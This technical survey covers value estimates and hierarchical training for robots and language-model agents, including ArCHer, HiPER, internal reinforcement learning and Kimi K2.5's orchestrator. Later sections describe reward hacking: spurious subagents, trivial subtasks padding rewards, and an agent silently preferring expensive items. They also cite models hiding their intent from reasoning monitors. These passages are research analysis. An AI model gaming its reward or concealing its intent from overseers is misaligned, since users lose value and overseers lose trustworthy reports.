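Suppose the network predicts that a robot needs 400 more steps to fold a shirt. If it predicts 330 after the next 50 steps, the advantage is −50 − 330 + 400 = 20, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If it predicts 380, the advantage is −30, perhaps because the robot dropped a sleeve.

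RECAP turns each advantage into a text label, "Advantage: positive" or "Advantage: negative", depending on whether it exceeds a threshold for the task. The policy then trains on all the data, with the label as an input. In operation, the label is always "positive", so the robot imitates the better part of its experience. People can also take over from the robot partway through an attempt to correct a mistake, and their corrections always get the positive label.

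The effect resembles the soft reweighting described earlier. By the rules of probability,

π(a | positive) ∝ π(a) · P(positive | a)

If the robot grasps a cup by the handle 40% of the time and by the body 60% of the time, and 80% of handle grasps and 20% of body grasps earn a positive label, the weights are 0.32 and 0.12. Conditioning on the positive label therefore raises the share of handle grasps to 0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12), or 73%. An action that never occurs in the data still has a probability of zero, which is one reason the human corrections are useful.

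The model also has a small hierarchy of its own, because it writes a short description of its next subtask, such as "pick up the coffee cup", less often than it chooses actions. The advantage label comes after this description in the input, so it affects the actions but not the choice of subtask.

Amin and colleagues compared the final model with an earlier version that had learned from demonstrations but not from its own attempts. The final model more than doubled successes per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and cut the failure rate by about half. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, and one robot made espresso for 13 hours.

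The gains come partly from the additional data and partly from the labelling method, since two other ways of training on the same data with the same value estimates did much worse on T-shirts and shorts. In another test, a folded T-shirt counted as a success only if the collar faced up. After two rounds of 600 attempts each, without human corrections, the robot succeeded 97% of the time.

### A humanoid that stopped after one bag

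In *Closing the Lab-to-Store Gap*, Sala Sisó, Silvério and colleagues (2026) adapted RECAP to a humanoid robot that restocks crisps in a replica supermarket. The robot takes a bag from a box, turns to a shelf, places the bag and turns back for the next one. They started with 81 demonstrations and collected 116 autonomous attempts over two rounds. They tested each version on 50 single-bag attempts and measured in separate runs how many bags the robot could place in a row without a manual reset.

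| Version | Success | Time per successful bag | Most bags in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic fine-tuning | 0% | – | 0 |
| Improved data and control | 32% | 24.3 s | 4 |
| After one round of RECAP | 42% | 22.4 s | 1 |
| After two rounds | 22% | 21.1 s | 1 |

Most of the improvement came before RECAP, from changes such as adding wrist cameras and removing poor demonstrations. With only 50 attempts per version, the rise from 32% to 42% could be due to chance. The drop to 22% is somewhat stronger evidence of a real difference, although the uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

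Training made the robot faster at placing one bag, but the robot stopped turning back to the box for the next. The value is highest when a bag is on the shelf and lower for the poses on the way back, so turning back earned a low advantage and training suppressed it. Sala Sisó and colleagues suggest changing the reward or the definition of an episode, for example by treating the return as a subtask. For now, they command the robot back to its starting pose.

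### Acting at run time and acting in training

The humanoid's fault was in its trained policy, so removing it would take new labels and more training. In Agile But Safe, an engineer can change the threshold or replace the value network without retraining the running policy. The system can also record each value and each switch, which makes it easier to see why the robot slowed down.

Using a value estimate at run time takes extra computation. Hume generates and scores five candidates for every decision, and Park, Kim and colleagues found that a large vision-language model took over 700 times as long to score candidates as their small scorer. A policy trained with RECAP avoids this extra computation.

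When a robot enters an unfamiliar situation, a value estimate that runs alongside the policy may detect the danger and intervene, as the safety checks in the motorway driving system did. A policy that only learned from value estimates has no such check. But the run-time check is useful only if the estimate is still accurate in that situation, and only for the harms it measures.

### What the estimates leave out

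Agile But Safe's value measures collisions and arrival, so a robot carrying an open cup could brake hard enough to spill it and still get a good value. Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) argue in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* that robot safety should also cover spills, breakages and toppled objects, which are hard to define by formula but easy to recognise in an image.

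They trained a classifier to recognise such failures, along with a world model, a network that predicts how a scene will change after each action. Their safety value is

V(z) = min{ ℓ(z), max over actions a of V(z′) }

Here z is the world model's internal description of the scene, and ℓ(z) is negative if the classifier detects a failure. A negative value estimate means that the robot can no longer avoid failure. For example, once a robot has yanked an open bag of sweets upwards, it may be too late to prevent a spill. When the value estimate gets too low, a safety policy takes over. The method reduced failures by 63.6% compared with a policy trained by imitation. It can protect only against the kinds of failure that people have labelled.

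Task-success values have a different gap, because they don't measure how the robot succeeds. Hume's reward is the same whether the robot sets a pot down gently or drops it into place. RECAP's reward also favours speed. Suppose sliding a full cup across a counter takes 30 fewer steps than lifting it. If sliding spills the coffee once in 50 attempts, and the penalty for a failure equals 1,000 steps, the expected penalty is 20 steps, so sliding still scores better by an average of 10 steps. If sliding also scratches the counter every time, the scratches don't lower the reward unless someone counts them as failures.

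Human raters can close some of this gap because they provide RECAP's success labels. The collar test shows that a stricter definition of success can change how the robot does the task, but someone has to think of a requirement before raters can apply it.

### Errors outside the training data

Even when the reward covers the right harms, the estimate may be wrong in situations that the training data don't cover. Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) show this in *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*. They trained a world model on images of a simulated car that never entered a certain danger zone. When the car's actions would have taken it into the zone, the model predicted that it would jump to a safe place elsewhere in the image. A safety value based on these predictions rates driving into the zone as safe, although the definition of failure is correct.

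Their remedy is to treat uncertainty as a kind of failure. They train several networks to predict the next state and measure how much they disagree, written u. The safety margin becomes

min{ ℓ(z), κ·(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant and ε is a threshold set using familiar data that they kept out of training. If the disagreement exceeds ε, the margin is negative and the system treats the situation as a failure to avoid.

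They tested this on a simulated arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. The table covers 1,000 starting positions.

| Safety filter | Safe success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Ordinary | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| Conservative value training (CQL) | 63% | 33% | 4% |
| Conservative value training (COMBO) | 47% | 41% | 12% |
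| Uncertainty-aware | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The uncertainty-aware filter prevented half of the failures, but it overrode 38% of the robot's actions, compared with 7% for the ordinary filter. The two conservative methods lower the value of unfamiliar actions without measuring uncertainty, and neither did better than the ordinary filter. Hume's value head relies on a related penalty, so this result is a reason not to assume that the penalty is sufficient protection. Hume may not have the same weakness, though, because its tasks and training differ.

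Agile But Safe has similar limits. Its value network learned only from stationary obstacles. The real robot dodged people and a moving pushchair, but He and colleagues warn that it may collide with anything that moves faster than the recovery policy can. Its only collision in the corridor happened because the network that estimates distances missed objects in the dim light and gave the value network wrong inputs. The collision rate also depended on the value network's training signal. It was 5.7% when the signal rose over the ten steps before a collision, and 14.7% when the signal changed abruptly at the moment of collision.

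Learning can also lead a policy into unfamiliar situations. Sala Sisó and colleagues think this is why their humanoid got worse in the second round. As its own attempts made up more of the data, the human demonstrations, which covered a wider range of successful behaviour, had less influence. The robot's balancing and foot placement also changed its view of the shelf from one attempt to the next, which made the advantage estimates noisier.

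Disagreement between networks may not reveal such problems. When Sala Sisó and colleagues tried several value heads on the same image encoder, the heads gave almost identical estimates, but this agreement doesn't show that the estimates were right. Seo and colleagues likewise caution that a world model can be wrong about familiar situations, and that their filter would not detect those errors. The humanoid researchers built a separate monitor that measures how far the robot's current pose is from those in the training data. They used it to investigate the drop in success, and suggest that it could also signal when the robot needs human help during operation.

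## Language-model agents with a slower critic or planner

A language-model agent has two natural time scales. It writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and after tens or hundreds of tokens it completes a turn, such as a search query, a command or a message to a customer. The outside world responds only after the turn is complete. Search results, for example, depend on the whole query rather than on any single token.

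Researchers have used the longer time scale in several ways. ArCHer learns a value estimate for whole turns and uses it to train the policy that chooses each token. In HiPER, the model writes a subgoal and keeps it for several turns. Internal reinforcement learning steers a model through its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. The systems differ in how much of the slow layer's influence a person can read, which matters if the task reward is wrong.

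### One reward for hundreds of tokens

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual way to train a language model by reinforcement learning. The state is the text so far, and the action is the next token. The reward is typically zero until the end, when the model gets a single score, for example 1 if it bought the right shirt. Nearly all systems set the discount factor γ to 1, so the delay doesn't reduce the reward's value.

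The most common methods give every token in an attempt the same credit. In GRPO, the model attempts the same task several times. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If success earns a reward of 1 and failure earns 0, and two of eight attempts succeed, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Every token in the successful attempts then gets an advantage of 1.7, and every token in the failed ones gets −0.6.

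Suppose each attempt has 10 turns of 40 tokens. If an attempt succeeds despite wasting three turns on the wrong page, training reinforces those 120 tokens as strongly as the 40 that found the shirt. When an attempt with nine good turns and one bad one fails, training discourages all 400 tokens, including those from the good turns. These errors average out over enough attempts, because good turns occur more often in successes. But an agent that interacts with websites or people may be too slow or expensive to run that often.

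A critic that scores every token could give more precise credit, but it has to carry the final reward back through 400 steps. If a method shrinks the direct signal by 5% per step, about a billionth of it remains after 400 tokens, compared with 60% after 10 turns. Yang and colleagues list this fading as a known problem for critics in long chains of reasoning. A critic also needs a lot of memory and compute, since it is typically as large as the model it trains. Methods without a critic have become the default for these reasons, and because generating many answers to the same prompt takes little compute.

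### ArCHer: a critic for whole turns

Zhou, Zanette and colleagues (2024), in *ArCHer*, kept the critic but let it score whole turns. It estimates both Q(s, a) and V(s), where the state s is the conversation so far and the action a is a complete reply. Training moves each estimate towards a target:

- Q(s, a) moves towards r + γ·V(s′), where r is the reward after the turn and s′ is the conversation after the world has responded.
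- V(s) moves towards the average of Q(s, a) over replies that the current policy would write.

The policy still chooses one token at a time. At the end of a turn it receives the reply's advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), as its reward. Training changes the policy to raise

A(s, a) · [ log π(a₁ | s) + log π(a₂ | s, a₁) + … ]

where a₁, a₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. They all share the reply's advantage, so credit is still uniform within a turn, but it now differs between turns.

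In the game Twenty Questions, for example, the agent loses 1 point for each question that does not name the hidden word. Suppose V is −12 before a question, and the answer narrows the possibilities enough to raise V to −9. Ignoring discounting, Q for that question is −1 + (−9) = −10, so its advantage is −10 − (−12) = 2. The question gets this credit even if the agent later loses the game.

The critic can learn from all past conversations, including those from older versions of the policy. HIRO had to relabel its old records because the same subgoal produced different movements as the worker changed. But ArCHer's high-level action is the text of the reply, so a search engine responds to a given query in the same way whichever version of the policy wrote it. The policy trains on the critic's scores for fresh replies, which requires no new interaction with the environment.

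Zhou and colleagues also derived bounds on the squared error of the advantage estimates for turn-level and token-level critics. In the worst case, the token-level bound is γ√L times as large as the turn-level bound, where L is the maximum number of tokens in a turn. With γ = 0.95 and L = 64, it is 7.6 times as large.

#### Results from 2024

The researchers tested ArCHer on a text-based detective game, a city-guessing game, two versions of Twenty Questions, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. On Twenty Questions, ArCHer reached an average score of about −17 with fewer than 1,000 samples, while PPO, a standard method that discards its data after each update, needed more than 100,000. The claim that ArCHer is about 100 times as sample-efficient comes from this comparison. However, −17 is a low score, since a model that only imitated recorded games scored −16.8 in a separate test on fixed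 data.

ArCHer also had the best final results on every task except the detective game, where it tied with an earlier method. In WebShop, it trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to outperform the much stronger GPT-3.5 with expert-written prompts.

CHAI, one of the methods compared with ArCHer, uses the same kind of critic to select replies rather than to train the model. A frozen model generates five replies, and the critic picks the best one (best-of-N selection). CHAI improved faster at first because ArCHer's critic needs time to become accurate, but it often ended with a lower score. The researchers suspect that choosing among a frozen model's replies leaves little room for improvement.

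The critic's errors did the most damage when the agent learned only from a fixed set of recorded games and could not try out its replies. The ordinary training rule then lowered the score to −20, the worst possible, because the policy moved towards replies that were missing from the data and that the critic overrated. Hume's training tries to prevent the same problem. A more cautious version imitated the recorded replies, giving more weight to those with a high advantage, and scored −14.1.

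These results are now mainly of historical interest. Most of the experiments used GPT-2, with about 100 million parameters. The largest model had 7 billion parameters and was tested only on a version of Twenty Questions with ten possible words. The method also needed thousands of interactions, which is too many for it to learn from live conversations with people.

ArCHer is only loosely hierarchical, because its slow layer never sends commands to the fast layer. As in π\*0.6, the value estimate affects the policy only during training.

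### HiPER: subgoals in plain words

Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *HiPER*, give the slow layer an explicit command. At every turn, a language model writes three things in order:

- KEEP or SWITCH, which determines whether the current subgoal continues;
- the subgoal, which the model copies if it chose KEEP and rewrites if it chose SWITCH;
- an action, such as opening a drawer.

In one recorded household task, the HiPER agent wrote the subgoal "find and cool a cup" and kept it while checking three countertops. After picking up a cup, it switched to a new subgoal and went to the fridge. The planner and executor are the same network and differ only in which part of the output they write. In the options framework, a subgoal is an option that the model generates during the task, and SWITCH is the decision to terminate it. HiPER therefore fits the strict definition of hierarchical reinforcement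 learning much better than ArCHer does.

#### Splitting the credit

HiPER learns two value estimates. V_high(s) is the expected return when the agent is about to choose a new subgoal, and V_low(s, o) is the expected return when it continues with subgoal o. HiPER computes a separate advantage for each of the three decisions.

For a subgoal that lasts k turns, the basic signal is the option equation again:

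(discounted rewards during the k turns) + γᵏ·V_high(state at the next switch) − V_high(state at the start)

For a single action, the signal is the reward plus γ times the value of the next state, minus V_low for the current state. The next state's value is V_low while the subgoal continues and V_high when it ends, so the executor's last action gets credit for leaving the planner in a state with a high V_high. The system then adds the same signal from later actions, with less weight on those further ahead.

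The decision to switch depends on the gain V_high(s) − V_low(s, o), which estimates how much better it is to choose again than to continue with o. Sutton and colleagues used the same comparison to interrupt options while an agent runs, whereas HiPER uses it to train the agent to decide when to switch.

Suppose success is worth 10 points and discounting is negligible. V_high is 5 at the start of a task and 7 once the agent has found a cup, so the subgoal of finding one gets an advantage of 2. During the search, the agent opens an empty drawer and V_low falls from 5.5 to 5.2, so that action gets an advantage of −0.3 even though the search as a whole went well. Once the agent has the cup, continuing to search is worth only 6, so the gain from switching is 7 − 6 = 1. If the agent had a 40% chance of switching, the signal is (1 − 0.4) × 1 = 0.6 if it chose SWITCH and (0 − 0.4) × 1 = −0.4 if it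 chose KEEP.

#### Where the gains came from

The researchers trained the open model Qwen2.5 in versions with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters. They used WebShop and ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks that last up to 50 turns. The table gives success rates averaged over three training runs. GiGPO, the strongest earlier method, refines GRPO by also comparing actions that different attempts took in the same situation. The GiGPO figures, and the WebShop figures for PPO and GRPO, come from the GiGPO paper.

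| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 68.2% | 51.5% | 82.8% | 68.7% |
| GRPO | 71.1% | 56.8% | 85.4% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 86.7% | 67.4% | 90.8% | 75.2% |
| HiPER | 95.3% | 71.4% | 97.4% | 83.3% |

The gains were especially large on some tasks with several dependent stages. When the task was to find two objects and put both away, the smaller model succeeded 91.3% of the time with HiPER and 56.1% with PPO. HiPER also trained faster, with the larger model passing 80% on ALFWorld after about 50 training steps, compared with about 140 for PPO and GRPO. The smaller model's lead over GiGPO on WebShop is less certain, because HiPER's results there varied by 9 points between runs.

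Part of HiPER's improvement comes from its output format alone. When Peng and colleagues had the other methods write subgoals the same way, PPO's success rate with the smaller model on ALFWorld rose from 68.2% to 81.3% and GiGPO's rose from 86.7% to 91.1%, but GRPO's did not improve. That leaves about half of HiPER's 27-point lead over PPO to be explained by its training method.

HiPER also subtracts a small penalty from the reward every time the agent writes KEEP, to stop it from keeping one subgoal for a whole task. In a separate test without the penalty, success fell from 95.3% to 76.6%, below the 81.3% for PPO with the same format. Splitting credit therefore seems to need the penalty to outperform PPO.

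This penalty is a proxy reward, because users don't care how often the agent changes its subgoal. At the best setting, 0.3 per turn, a successful 30-turn task with four subgoals incurs 26 penalties, which total 7.8 points, compared with 10 for success. An agent could avoid them by writing SWITCH at every turn. In practice, switching became more frequent early in training and then levelled off, and the agent still held subgoals for several turns. Penalties between 0.1 and 0.5 all gave success rates above 90%.

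The accuracy of the value estimate matters too. With a critic of only 0.5 billion parameters, the smaller agent's overall success on ALFWorld fell to 87.5%, and its success on the two-object tasks fell from 91.3% to 39.3%. For the larger agent, a critic of 1.5 billion parameters was nearly as good as a full-sized one.

### Internal reinforcement learning: steering through activations

HiPER's planner must express its commands in words, whereas *Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues, 2025) places them inside the network. The slow layer reads the activations halfway through a trained model, changes them, and keeps applying the same change until it is time for a new one. The fast layer is the model itself, which still predicts one action at a time.

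The experiments use small navigation tasks and no language. In one, an agent on a 7-by-7 grid must visit coloured squares in a given order. In the other, the simulated four-legged ant does the same on a 4-by-4 grid while controlling eight joints. The agent gets a reward of 1 for completing the sequence and nothing otherwise. Visiting a colour out of order ends the attempt.

#### Training the controller

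In the first of three training stages, a model learns to predict the next action in recordings of expert agents. The recordings contain no rewards or labels showing where each expert was heading. Even so, a simple classifier could partly recover the expert's current subgoal from the model's activations. On the grid, its accuracy was about 30% in the early layers and 50% from the middle of the model onwards, compared with about 25% for guessing among the four possible subgoals.

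In the second stage, the researchers freeze this model and train the controller. At each step, the controller proposes a code of eight numbers, written z̃. A gate β between 0 and 1 mixes the proposal with the previous code:

z = β·z̃ + (1 − β)·(previous z)

The old code stays in use when β is near 0, and the new code replaces it when β is near 1. A small network turns the code into a matrix U, and the controller adds U·e to the model's activations e.

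The controller learns to help the frozen model predict the experts' actions. During training, it receives each whole recording, including the future, because an expert's destination often becomes clear only later. A penalty limits how much information the codes can carry, so the controller does best by sending a code for the next destination and keeping it in place until the expert arrives. The gate learned to switch almost exactly when the expert's subgoal changed, although nobody had labelled those moments.

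In the third stage, reinforcement learning trains a new policy that sees only the past and replaces the part of the controller that could see the future. This policy chooses a code, which influences the frozen model's actions until the gate opens and the policy chooses again. The system compares each attempt's reward with the average of its batch, much as GRPO does, instead of learning a value estimate. The slow layer is therefore a policy trained on the final reward, not a critic.

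#### Why exploration is easier

The final task on the grid is a sequence of 12 colours, made up of six subgoals of two colours each. The recordings contain only three subgoals at a time, never in the order the final task requires. Acting alone, the frozen model tends to reproduce the sequences it was trained on. It completes the final task about once in a million attempts, too rarely to learn it through ordinary fine-tuning.

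Choosing codes at random is a much better way to search, because the agent needs six good choices instead of dozens of moves, and each choice produces sensible movement towards some target. If each code led reliably to one of the four subgoals, a random series of six choices would be right once in 4⁶ = 4,096 attempts on average. Real codes are less reliable than that.

Holding a code also makes credit easier to assign. In ordinary fine-tuning, random variation in every action adds noise to the training signal, so the noise grows with the length of the task. Only the choices of code add noise in internal reinforcement learning. In one comparison, the researchers forced the controller to choose a new code at every step. This version also succeeded unusually often at the start, but further training did not make its policy reliable.

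The full method learned both tasks to a high success rate. Neither ordinary fine-tuning of the same model nor CompILE, an earlier hierarchical method, succeeded within a million attempts. For the ant, the researchers divided success rates by the expert's rate of about 70%, so a score near 100% means that the agent succeeded in about 70% of attempts, as the expert did.

Freezing the model was essential. When Kobayashi and colleagues trained the model and controller together, the controller usually switched once at the start and never again, and reinforcement learning then failed. They caution that their tasks are simple and controlled. They propose reasoning in language models as a next step, though useful subgoals there may be harder to separate than coloured squares.

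### If the task reward is wrong

None of these studies trains an agent on a deliberately wrong task reward, so the effects described here are inferences from how the systems work. Suppose a customer asks a shopping agent for a plain blue T-shirt. The reward should be 1 for any matching shirt, but it also includes 0.01 for every dollar of the price. If two shirts match equally well, the $20 shirt earns 1.2 and the $60 shirt earns 1.6.

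In ArCHer, the error would reach the policy through the critic. If the agent chooses each shirt half the time, V is 1.4 and the expensive shirt has an advantage of 0.2, which ArCHer applies to every token in the turn that selects it. The error also spreads to earlier turns, because a search for "premium blue T-shirt" leads to pages with a higher V, and so the tokens of that query become more likely too. After training, the policy itself prefers the expensive shirt, and the agent's messages may never mention that preference. Engineers who kept the critic could still find the error by using it to score both purchases, but only if they thought to compare shirts that differ in price.

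In HiPER, the planner would get more credit for subgoals that lead to expensive shirts, and might start to write "find a premium blue T-shirt". A person could notice this by reading a few subgoals per task instead of hundreds of tokens. They could check HIRO's target positions and a trained orchestrator's written instructions in a similar way.

But the error may not appear in the subgoal. HiPER's executor trains on the same task reward as its planner, so it could learn to pick the $60 shirt even when the subgoal is only "find a blue T-shirt". The network also receives the full task when it generates an action, and nothing forces the action to follow from the subgoal. Researchers could test whether actions depend on subgoals by replacing the subgoals and seeing whether the actions change to match. If they don't, the subgoals are a poor guide to the agent's behaviour.

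Penalising suspicious subgoals could make them less informative. Yang and colleagues describe work by Baker and colleagues in which models reasoned in writing before answering, and strong penalties for undesirable reasoning led them to hide their intent behind harmless-looking text. The same could happen to subgoals if designers penalised the word "premium" but left the price in the reward.

With internal control, the wrong reward would favour certain codes, and a person couldn't tell from a code's eight numbers that it had to do with price. People can still investigate a code by imposing it and watching the result. When Kobayashi and colleagues imposed a code for "go to blue" on the ant partway through a run, it reached the blue square 36% of the time, compared with 23% without the code. The code clearly had the expected effect, but a person could not have used it to predict the outcome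 of any single run. Both this test and the classifier need a list of possible subgoals, which is easy to write for four colours, but a language model could pursue goals that nobody had thought to include.

However, internal control is easier to undo. The underlying model stays frozen, so switching off the controller restores the model's original behaviour exactly. ArCHer and HiPER change the language model's weights, so removing the preference for expensive shirts would require an earlier copy of the model or more training with a corrected reward.

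## Kimi K2.5: training the orchestrator and freezing its subagents

In Kimi K2.5, an open model that Moonshot AI released in January 2026, the slow layer is an orchestrator that gives commands in words, as HiPER's planner does. The fast layer consists of subagents and is kept frozen, as in internal reinforcement learning. The subagents work on different parts of a task at the same time, whereas a single agent searching a hundred websites one after another would be slow and might fill its context window before it finished.

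Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K2.5* (2026), describes the training method. The orchestrator can search, browse and run code. It also has one tool that creates a subagent with a name and a written role, and another that gives a subagent a task and returns a single message when it finishes. The orchestrator therefore receives the subagent's conclusions but not every search behind them. In some tests a subagent may take up to 100 steps, so one decision by the orchestrator can set off hundreds of actions. In the options framework, a subagent with a written task is an option that runs until it reports back.

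Moonshot trains the orchestrator without a value estimator, by comparing several attempts at the same task, much as GRPO does.

### Why the subagents stay fixed

The subagents are copies of earlier versions of the model, and training changes only the orchestrator. Moonshot's researchers give two reasons for this.

One problem with training the orchestrator and subagents together is that the final answer doesn't show which subagents worked well, just as a single reward doesn't separate an agent's good turns from its bad ones. ArCHer uses a turn-level critic to assign credit across turns. Moonshot instead freezes the subagents and treats their messages as observations, like search results, so only the orchestrator's decisions need credit.

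The other reason to freeze the subagents is that training them alongside the orchestrator is unstable. If they learned too, their behaviour would keep changing while the orchestrator learned to use them, which is the problem HIRO's relabelling is meant to correct. Freezing probably does less harm here than it did in HIRO's harder tasks, because a language model can already search and read.

Freezing the subagents doesn't determine how much credit the orchestrator's own decisions deserve. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (Zhang, 2026) points out that measuring the effect of creating a subagent requires comparing the outcomes with and without it from the same starting point. An ordinary training record contains only one of these outcomes.

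### Paying for subagents

The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

r = λ₁·r_parallel + λ₂·r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures the success and quality of the final result.
- r_parallel rewards creating subagents.
- r_finish rewards subagents for completing the subtasks they receive.

The reward includes the two extra terms because, without them, training tended to settle on an orchestrator that did everything itself, which the researchers call serial collapse. This probably happens because an inexperienced orchestrator splits tasks badly, so it scores better at first by working alone, and training discourages splitting before the orchestrator can learn to do it well.

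Rewarding the orchestrator for creating subagents encourages it to try them, but it can then earn the reward by creating many useless ones. The researchers call this spurious parallelism and describe it as reward hacking. They added r_finish to prevent it and reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that only the task result counted at the end. Zhang describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup, but *Kimi K2.5* defines it as an incentive to create subagents, which is why the orchestrator could earn it with useless ones.

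The researchers also limit each attempt by its critical steps, a measure of how long the job takes when subagents work side by side. A job consists of stages, and in each stage the orchestrator either uses a tool itself or starts a group of subagents. The measure is

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

This limit is separate from the three reward terms. Many training tasks were too long for a single agent to complete easily within it, which favoured splitting them without any instruction to do so.

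For example, suppose a job needs 30 searches, ten on each of three subjects. A correct answer earns 1, each subagent created adds 0.05, and the finish term adds 0.5 times the share of subagents that complete their subtasks. These weights are invented because Moonshot doesn't publish its own. An idle subagent stops after one step with nothing done. A trivial subagent gets a pointless subtask, such as looking up today's date, and completes it in one step.

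| Plan | Critical steps | Reward without finish term | Reward with finish term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator does all 30 searches | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| The same, plus ten idle subagents | 32 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| The same, plus ten trivial subagents | 32 | 1.50 | 2.00 |
| Three subagents do ten searches each | 11 | 1.15 | 1.65 |
| The same, plus ten trivial subagents | 11 | 1.65 | 2.15 |

Adding ten idle subagents to a plan raises its reward by half and makes the job two steps longer. Without the finish term, this plan scores 1.50 and beats the sensible plan with three working subagents, which scores 1.15. The finish term raises the sensible plan's score to 1.65 and leaves the idle plan's at 1.50, so the sensible plan wins.

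### What the finish term might invite

The finish term rewards completed subtasks, and trivial subtasks are the easiest to complete. In the example, an orchestrator that does all the searches itself and hands out ten trivial subtasks earns 2.00, more than the sensible plan. A limit of 20 critical steps would prevent this, because the orchestrator couldn't finish its 30 searches. The limit would still allow ten trivial subtasks to be added to the sensible plan, because they run alongside the real work and, among the subagents, only the slowest one's steps count toward the limit.

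This shortcut is easier or harder depending on what counts as completing a subtask, which Moonshot doesn't define precisely. It would be harder if a judge checked whether each subtask was useful. Freezing the subagents also helps a little, because they can't learn to falsely report success, but the orchestrator could still learn to word its assignments so they are easy to declare finished.

Reducing the weights to zero is the stronger protection. Trivial subtasks then add nothing to the reward, and every plan that reaches the right answer within the step limit scores 1. HiPER's penalty for keeping a subgoal, by contrast, stays in the reward throughout training. But zero weights don't penalize trivial subtasks, so an orchestrator that had learned to add them might continue unless they harmed the answer or used up the step limit. Moonshot also describes a general reward for using fewer tokens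 but doesn't specify whether it counts the subagents' tokens.

Moonshot's results don't show whether any of this happened. Accuracy and the number of subagents working at once both rose during training, which is consistent with useful splitting, with or without some padding. Moonshot reports accuracy, running time and critical steps, but not the share of subtasks that contributed to the answer. A direct test would be to remove subagents' messages one at a time and count how often the final answer stays the same, before and after the weights on the extra rewards reach zero.

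### Moonshot's results

The researchers compared the full system with a single K2.5 agent on three sets of tasks. BrowseComp tasks involve finding obscure facts on the web, and WideSearch tasks involve compiling large tables of information. The third set is Moonshot's own and includes bulk downloads and very long documents.

| Benchmark | Single agent | With subagents |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6% | 78.4% |
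| WideSearch | 72.7% | 79.0% |
| Moonshot's own tasks | 41.6% | 58.3% |

In the BrowseComp comparison, the single agent failed automatically whenever its text exceeded the model's limit. When the researchers let it discard its history and continue, it scored 74.9%, which leaves only 3.5 points of the 17.8-point gain for subagents. Splitting the work among subagents still took far fewer critical steps. The large gain on Moonshot's own tasks is unsurprising because Moonshot designed them to suit parallel work.

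On WideSearch, the subagents also cut the time needed to reach a score of 30% by a factor of 3, and a score of 70% by a factor of 4.5. The launch post on Kimi, Moonshot's product site, reports an 80% reduction in running time on internal tests. These measurements of time don't include the total work the subagents do. According to Moonshot AI's *Agent Swarm*, a help page for users, these tasks use significantly more credits than ordinary ones.

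These comparisons test the whole system against one agent, so they don't separate the benefit of training the orchestrator from the benefit of having subagents at all, or show what each reward term contributed.

### More subagents, but not the largest time saving

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, August 2026) tested ten models as orchestrators on 400 tasks of eight kinds. The orchestrators all used the same pool of six smaller models as subagents, and could not use tools or answer a task alone. The researchers measured the average number of subagents running at once and the "parallelism gain", the total time of all model and tool calls divided by the time the job took.

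Kimi K2.5 kept the most subagents running, but Gemini 3 Flash had the highest gain with a moderate number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 ran slightly fewer than Kimi and did at least as well. This is only weak evidence that Kimi's training led it to run more subagents than was useful. The models' training also differs in many other ways, and subagents can waste time waiting for each other.

The measure of gain doesn't distinguish useful work from useless work either. If ten extra subagents run pointless searches throughout a 30-minute job, the total time of all calls goes up and the job looks more efficient. Comparing the job's time with a single agent's time on the same job, as Moonshot did on WideSearch, avoids this problem.

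Kimi K2.5 came ninth of the ten in average accuracy, with 32.8% against 50.5% for GPT-5.4. It came second both at finding the causes of software failures and in a treasure hunt that required different kinds of helper. On tasks from WideSearch, it scored only 12.1%, although Moonshot had reported 79.0% on that benchmark. The two tests used different tools, task samples and subagents, so the scores don't contradict each other, but they suggest that an orchestrator trained with copies of its own model may do less well with unfamiliar subagents.

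Gao and colleagues also checked whether subagents help only because they use more computing power. They let a single Claude Haiku 4.5 agent revise its work until it had cost as much as a group led by the same model. The group did better on three of four kinds of task. On long documents, for example, it scored 40.5%, compared with 31.3% for the single agent. The group could use other models, which may explain part of its lead.

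### Subagents in coding

Coding is a harder test for subagents than web search, because the parts of a program have to work together. *When Are Parallel Subagents Effective for Coding?* (Lyu, Yin and Zhang, 2026) studied this in November 2026 with OpenAI's coding product Codex. An agent had to build a whole program, alone or with the option of using subagents, and the program was scored on hidden tests. On randomly chosen tasks, subagents raised the share of tests passed by about 1 to 5 percentage points and cost 2.6 to 3.8 times as much. At equal cost, a single agent did as well or better. Two runs of the same setup on the same task differed by about 7 points on average, so the gain is visible only across many tasks.

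Subagents helped more on hard tasks, but less with each new model. They added 8.8 points with GPT-5.6 Sol, 6.0 with GPT-6 Sol and 2.8 with GPT-6.1 Sol. Much of the benefit seems to have come from extra checking. On these tasks the agent could run the original program it was trying to rebuild, but a single GPT-5.6 Sol agent tended to stop as soon as its few checks passed. One added sentence, telling it to try out the original program thoroughly first, raised its score by 6.7 points at about one and a half times the cost. The sentence no longer helped the newest model, which already checked its work for longer.

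A finish term can miss faults in how the subtasks' results fit together, as happened in one of the longer runs. The main agent was building a Lua interpreter. It wrote the core itself and gave each of nine standard libraries to a subagent. Two of the libraries needed access to the core's record of running functions, but no agent had provided it. This accounted for 69 of the 76 tests that a single agent's version passed and this one failed. A reward for finished subtasks could still have rewarded all nine libraries, and only the final result would have revealed the fault.

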